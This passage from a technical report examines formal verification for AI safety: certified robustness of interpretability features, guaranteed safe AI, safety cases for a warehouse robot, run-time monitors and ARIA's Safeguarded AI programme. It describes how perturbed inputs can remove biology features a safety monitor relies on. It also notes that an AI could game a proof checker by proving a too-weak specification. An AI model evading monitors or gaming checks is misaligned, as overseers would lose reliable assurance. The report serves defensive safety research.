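| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.20 |

One example sentence asks how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment bought online. Four of the eight strongest features concern biology, and a safety monitor might use them to block the request. The box came from small changes to the sentence, such as replacing "someone" with "somebody". The search found a point in the box where all four biology features dropped out of the top eight.

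That point may not correspond to any sentence. If one paraphrase gives two neurons the values (0, 0) and another gives them (1, 1), the box also contains (0, 1), which neither paraphrase produced. Real paraphrases may therefore disturb the features less than the table shows, but the search may also have missed worse points in the box.

### Bounding the gap between a model and its replacement

A replacement network could have stable features and still be useless, for example if the same harmless features were always active, so Ladner and Althoff also check that the replacement matches the model. If *M* is the part of the model that the replacement *R* imitates, they want the smallest δ such that, for every point *h* in the box, every coordinate of *M*(*h*) − *R*(*h*) is between −δ and δ. For a sparse autoencoder, *M* returns its input unchanged.

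They find it by building a difference network, which feeds the same *h* to *M* and *R* and subtracts one output from the other. As with the two-input network earlier, keeping track of the shared input lets much of the calculation cancel. If *M* computes ReLU(*x*), *R* computes 0.9 ReLU(*x*), and *x* lies between −1 and 2, bounding *M* and *R* separately would allow a difference as large as 2, but the true difference is at most 0.2.

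The program doubles or halves δ until it has one value that the verifier can prove and one that it can't, and then narrows the gap between them. A separate search for bad points gives a lower limit on the true δ. A typical check of one sentence at one layer took 1.4 minutes on a laptop. For GPT-2's autoencoder, the proved bound was below 1 at layer 1 but much larger in later layers. The lower limit rose too, so the later replacements are less accurate, and the larger bounds aren't due only to a loose verifier.

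Ladner and Althoff then retrained GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder with a penalty on the size of the possible difference over each box. The proved bound fell by about 90 percent, and the average number of active features fell from 74 to 14.

The gap is still large after retraining. The median bound was about 50, while the box for the median test sentence extends only 0.69 from its centre in any direction. For a quarter of the sentences, the bound was above 870. In a separate test with very small boxes, extending 0.01 from the centre, retraining worsened the median bound from 11 to 30. Retraining improves the autoencoder's behaviour around the original sentence but reduces its accuracy on the sentence itself.

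The same calculation can prove that a feature stays among the 20 strongest. It finds the range of values each feature can take over the box, and a feature passes if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest value. Even after retraining, only two or three of the top 20 features passed. The true number may be higher, because the test counts every rival that could be strong somewhere in the box, even if they can't all be strong at the same point.

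Ladner and Althoff attribute the low number to the model itself. GPT-2 changes its next-word prediction for 21 percent of the minor paraphrases, and a faithful replacement should change its features when the model's computation changes. Their explanation is plausible, but the remaining gap and the pessimistic test could also contribute. To separate these causes, researchers could look only at paraphrases that leave the model's predictions unchanged.

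The proofs also treat each layer separately. Each layer's box comes from recorded activations, not from a proof about the layers before it, so a new paraphrase could produce activations outside it. To cover the whole model, a certifier must show that everything one block can output lies inside the box checked for the next block. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the current boxes are about five times too small for this, and enlarging them would loosen the bounds again. Even a complete chain of proofs would not guarantee that the replacement has a feature for every concept that matters. If it has no feature for growing pathogens, a monitor that reads the features cannot detect that concept.

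## From a certified abstraction to a safety claim

A certificate for an abstraction establishes one relation between one description and one system. A claim about an AI in use, such as "this robot rarely hits anyone in this warehouse", needs several relations to hold at once. To defend such a claim, engineers often write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) judges the formal proofs in a safety case partly by whether they are sound, how well the verified model matches the system that engineers built, and whether a reader can trace the assumptions.

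### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose building AI systems that come with a safety claim. Their "guaranteed safe AI" combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier has to produce a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification in the world model. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, if possible by including everything that can really happen and some things that can't.

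Nobody needs to understand the AI's internal workings, because the verifier can check its outputs instead. The delivery robot's planner could be any network, as long as the verifier approves each route before the robot drives it.

Without a world model, a specification can only restrict the AI's outputs. "Never send the motors more than a set voltage" is such a restriction. "Never hit a worker" needs a model that connects motor commands to workers. Dalrymple and colleagues sort world models into six levels, by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

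| Level | World model | Example for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | A robot trained only on recorded deliveries |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read | A network that predicts the next camera image |
| 2 | A learned source of causal models, which people test against models they already trust | A program that proposes braking models and should favour the engineers' own |
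| 3 | Causal models that human experts have audited in full | The four-state description, with every arrow and probability checked |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics | A braking model derived from the mechanics of wheels and floor |
| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world | The voltage limit, proved for every possible input |

Level 4 is where the proposal explicitly requires an abstraction certificate. The definition weakens the rule φ(*f*(*x*)) = *F*(φ(*x*)) to

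φ(*f*(*x*)) ≼ *F*(φ(*x*))

Here *f* is the physical process, *F* is the description, and φ may return more than one high-level state. The symbol ≼ means the description allows everything on the left and possibly more.

The proof that the robot's interval model covers the six-state warehouse has the same form, but it doesn't make the interval model Level 4. The six-state warehouse is itself an estimate, because nobody can derive the behaviour of its workers from physics. The certificate lets a verifier use the smaller model without adding a new source of error. An engineer can also mix levels, for example by using a Level 4 model for the brakes and a weaker one for the people.

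### Where proof stops and evidence starts

The interval model and the six-state model are both written down, so a computer can compare them completely. Only measurements link the six-state model to the warehouse, and they can support that link but not prove it. This holds even at Level 4, since the laws of physics are known from experiment. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the specification to forbid moving the system into conditions where those laws are not known to be accurate.

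A proof can show that an explanation of a network holds for its weights, but this leaves open whether the machine running the network computes what those weights specify. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), an essay on securing AI agents, calls such boundaries "the conditions under which formal evidence is meaningful" rather than weaknesses. That is fair, provided the people who rely on the proof are told what the boundaries are.

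### The robot's claim, link by link

Suppose the operator claims that a delivery run on the day shift ends in a collision with probability at most 0.15. (That would be an appalling record for a real warehouse, but the calculation is the same for smaller numbers.) The claim depends on five links:

1. **Harm to specification.** The specification forbids the state "collision". The operator assumes that this covers every harm the claim is supposed to exclude. A package that falls on a worker would not count.
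2. **Specification to description.** A verifier proves that the collision probability in the interval model is at most 0.138. This assumes that the verifier, or the small program that checks its proof, works correctly.
3. **Description to low-level model.** A second proof shows that the interval model allows everything the six-state model can do. It assumes that both use the same state map, so that "near a worker" means the same distance in each.
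4. **Low-level model to warehouse.** Logged runs support the probabilities. The operator assumes that future shifts resemble the logged ones, and that what happens next depends only on which of the six states the robot is in.
5. **Logged robot to deployed robot.** The operator assumes that the robot still has the same policy, sensors and brakes as when it produced the logs, and that its encoder doesn't hide unsafe states.

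Only the second and third links are proofs. The 0.138 figure also uses four measured limits from the fourth link: the risk of hitting a worker who faces the robot, the risk of hitting one who has turned away, the share of workers who have turned away, and how often the robot meets a worker before it can deliver. If each limit holds with 95 percent confidence, the operator can be only 80 percent confident that all four hold, because the four 5 percent chances of error may add up. For 95 percent confidence overall, each limit must hold with 98.75 percent confidence.

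The limits may also fail on some runs, for instance when a temporary crew takes over. In the worst case, every such run ends in a collision. If this happens on 1 percent of runs, the overall probability is at most 0.99 × 0.138 + 0.01, or about 0.147, which is still within the claim. At 2 percent it is about 0.155, and the claim no longer follows, although both proofs are still valid. The operator must therefore show that the limits fail on less than about 1.4 percent of runs, and a verifier cannot help show this.

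### Can anyone build a good enough world model?

One objection to guaranteed safe AI is that the world may be too complicated to model accurately, for example because of chaos. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that the most worrying AI systems are those that can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, sufficiently accurate models must be possible.

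This last argument seems the weakest of their replies. A dangerous AI needs only one plan that works and can stick to the parts of the world it predicts well, whereas a guarantee has to cover everything the AI might do, including in places that nobody predicts well. The AI's own model may also be as unreadable as the AI. Including uncertainty keeps the guarantee from being overstated but can make it uninformative, as happened with the learned models whose error bounds came out above 1.

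People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, and that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They propose using nondeterminism instead, which means listing what a person might do without saying how likely each action is, and proving safety for every action listed.

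For the robot, the list could be "walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second". Suppose the robot drives at 1.5 metres per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and brakes at 3 metres per second squared. It then needs 0.6 seconds and about 0.53 metres to stop, while the worker can cover 1.2 metres. If the robot starts braking whenever a worker is within 1.73 metres, it will always be stationary before they touch, and it doesn't need to predict the worker's intentions.

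At that speed, however, the robot can't pass anyone in a narrow aisle. At 0.5 metres per second the required distance falls to about 0.63 metres, so it could pass. A worker may still walk into the stationary robot, and whoever writes the specification has to decide whether that counts.

Conservative models of this kind are the best answer to the objection, but they work only where simple limits on behaviour, such as a maximum walking speed, are enough. There is no similar limit on what a person might do after reading a chatbot's advice.

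### Harms that the specification leaves out

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is hard to specify for a chatbot. Whether its advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and the situation, and people disagree about borderline cases. Engineers can substitute something easier to measure, but the substitute may stop tracking harm once a system optimises for it, which is known as Goodhart's law. For example, an operator might treat hard braking as a sign of danger, since near misses usually involve it. A planner trained to avoid hard braking could then learn to brake gently and too late.

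It can help to specify the behaviour of the whole system instead of its parts. Nobody can write down what makes an image a picture of a pedestrian, but "the car does not touch a pedestrian" is a usable requirement for the car. It can also help to start with narrow tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. Both would be valuable, though their specifications would fall far short of one for a general assistant.

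They also expect AI to help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two candidates disagree. However, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of language model agents, reports that automatic translations from ordinary language into formal logic are usually well formed but often have the wrong meaning. A proof that starts from a mistranslated specification gives false assurance, and nothing in the proof reveals the mistake.

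### When the world departs from the model

A third objection is that a proof about a model proves nothing about the world. The essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* observes that guaranteed safe AI would go far beyond the models that structural engineers use for buildings and bridges. Dalrymple and colleagues also cite bridges, as an example of what theory can achieve. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better understanding of engineering later cut the failure rate to under 0.4 percent per decade.

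The comparison with bridges is more encouraging for the warehouse than for security. An attacker looks for the weakest point in a system, and a capable AI with the wrong goals might too, whereas wind and traffic don't target a bridge's weakest joint. Attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying the hardware too, down to sensors and memory. Some gap between the model and the real system would always remain, but it would be at a lower level, where it should be harder to exploit.

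Nobody can prove that the world will keep matching the model, but the system can check whether it still does as it runs. In the self-driving car example, a monitor tests whether the world model's assumptions still hold. If they are about to fail, the car switches to a backup that is guaranteed to follow a smaller set of safety rules. For the robot, the backup could be to stop.

How fast a monitor can react depends on the assumption. If the model contains no forklifts, one forklift is enough to raise the alarm. A change in the share of workers who have turned away takes much longer to detect. Suppose the monitor counts these workers in blocks of 100 encounters and raises the alarm if a block contains 73 or more. If the true share is the permitted 60 percent, fewer than 1 percent of blocks cause a false alarm. If the share has risen to 80 percent, each block has about a 97 percent chance of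 raising the alarm. By the end of a block, the robot will have hit 18 workers on average, two more than the model allows.

Run-time monitoring is the most mature method that *Toward Safe LLM Agents* covers, and the only one with demonstrated use in production. Its guarantees cover only the next step or few steps. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, agents did not reliably complete the task safely even when most of their unsafe actions were blocked. A monitor therefore needs both a way to block actions and a backup that leaves the system in a safe state.

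### How ARIA changed its programme

Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest test of these ideas that this report describes. It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the lead author of the guaranteed safe AI proposal. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

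In November 2025 ARIA dropped the part of the programme meant to develop specialised AI for this work. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, explains that general models had improved faster than expected, so many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive without ARIA's money. Applications were about to close, and Dalrymple thought it more likely than not that none of the teams would win funding. The programme would instead widen its set of verification tools. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure.

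*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 thesis for the programme, sets out the new plan. The £18 million intended for machine learning now goes to tools that let large numbers of AI agents write models, specifications and proofs. International agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The thesis cites an earlier US defence programme in which verified software, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a helicopter with people on board.

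ARIA says it made this choice because AI-driven cyberattacks are an urgent threat and feedback comes faster in information technology. Another advantage of software is that the low-level system is a program, which a verifier can read in full. The equivalent of the fourth link in the robot's chain, from model to warehouse, is only whether a processor executes its instructions correctly. Cybersecurity is therefore a sensible place to start, but success there would be little evidence that anyone can certify a model of a warehouse, let alone an economy. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance and acknowledges that verification can't remove every risk.

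Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend mostly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, because people will still have to check those. The programme is therefore also funding ways to expose hidden assumptions and to compare incoming observations with the model at run time. The thesis leaves open how much AI can help if it is less reliable or less well aligned than hoped. It also says that people who receive a proof need a reason to believe it concerns their system and not another.

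### What cheap proofs change

The expectation about proofs is already coming true. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that its model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. According to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The project converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a crash.

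The proofs total about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 processor instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. A proof checker called Rocq checks them, so nobody has to read them. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

Going from a few chosen inputs to all inputs below a stated size is a large step. The specifications are still modest, because a library can return a wrong answer every time without crashing. For one component, the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib, Claude also proved that the code follows the published standard. The proofs for the 123 libraries apply only to code compiled for RISC-V processors, so a copy compiled for another type of processor needs its own proof.

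Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make the same distinction in *The proof is in the spec*. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in the matter, but their example is fair. An Anthropic engineer had the model Opus 5.5 formalise a piece of software and got 16 bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Finding bugs this way doesn't require a perfect specification, since anyone can confirm a bug by looking at the code, but showing that the code is correct does require one. Tolmach and Klaus conclude that the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of abstraction.

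Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, adds that a correct design doesn't automatically produce correct code. TLA+ is a language for describing designs, so the link from the design to the running program has to be established separately. ARIA is funding work on one such link. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project on the software that runs language models. That software uses elaborate shortcuts to save memory and time, and the project aims to prove that the fast version still computes what a simple mathematical definition requires. This applies Milner's comparison with the ideal program to language models. The proof would show that the computer runs the network correctly, but not whether the network's answers are safe.

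The call that funds Keystone states that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". This is right for proofs, because a small checker can reject a bad proof whoever wrote it. In the interview with ARIA, Dalrymple adds that such a checker is harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests, because the proof has to cover every case. The claim doesn't extend to specifications, because an AI that writes both the specification and the proof can satisfy the checker by proving a statement too weak to be useful, such as "a robot that never leaves its charging station is safe".

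Faster proofs also do not reduce the work of measurement. An AI might prove the robot's second and third links in minutes, but the operator still needs thousands of logged encounters for the fourth. As proofs get easier to produce, more of the remaining doubt will come from the links that depend on evidence, so reviewers should spend more of their time on those links.

### A reviewer's checklist

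| What to check | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|
| The specification covers the harms that the claim is supposed to exclude | Someone can describe a harmful run that meets it, or a system that does nothing passes |
| The certificate identifies the exact system, including software version, hardware and settings | The network has had further training since, or nobody can show that the proof concerns the deployed copy |
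| The state map gives every high-level state a definite meaning | Two people assign the same scene to different states, or a safe and an unsafe scene share one |
| The relation supports the kind of conclusion drawn | The claim says that the robot can deliver, but the certificate shows only that it never collides |
| A separate, small program has checked the proof | The only evidence is a "verified" message from the tool that searched for the proof |
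| Independent evidence links the low-level model to the world | The operator tested the model on the same logs used to build it |
| The domain includes the conditions of use | The robot goes somewhere, or works at a time, that the logs don't cover |
| The error applies to a whole run and to the worst case that matters | The certificate gives a per-step or average error, or a bound on a probability that exceeds 1 |
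| An explanation of a network beats suitable controls | An untrained network, or a rival explanation, scores about as well |
| The confidence levels and errors of all the links add up to the claim | Each link has its own 95 percent, and nobody has worked out the total |
| A monitor tests the assumptions during use and triggers a safe backup | Nobody has broken an assumption on purpose to see whether the alarm sounds in time |
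| The certificate states what would end its validity | The robot keeps learning, but the error estimate is still the one from before deployment |
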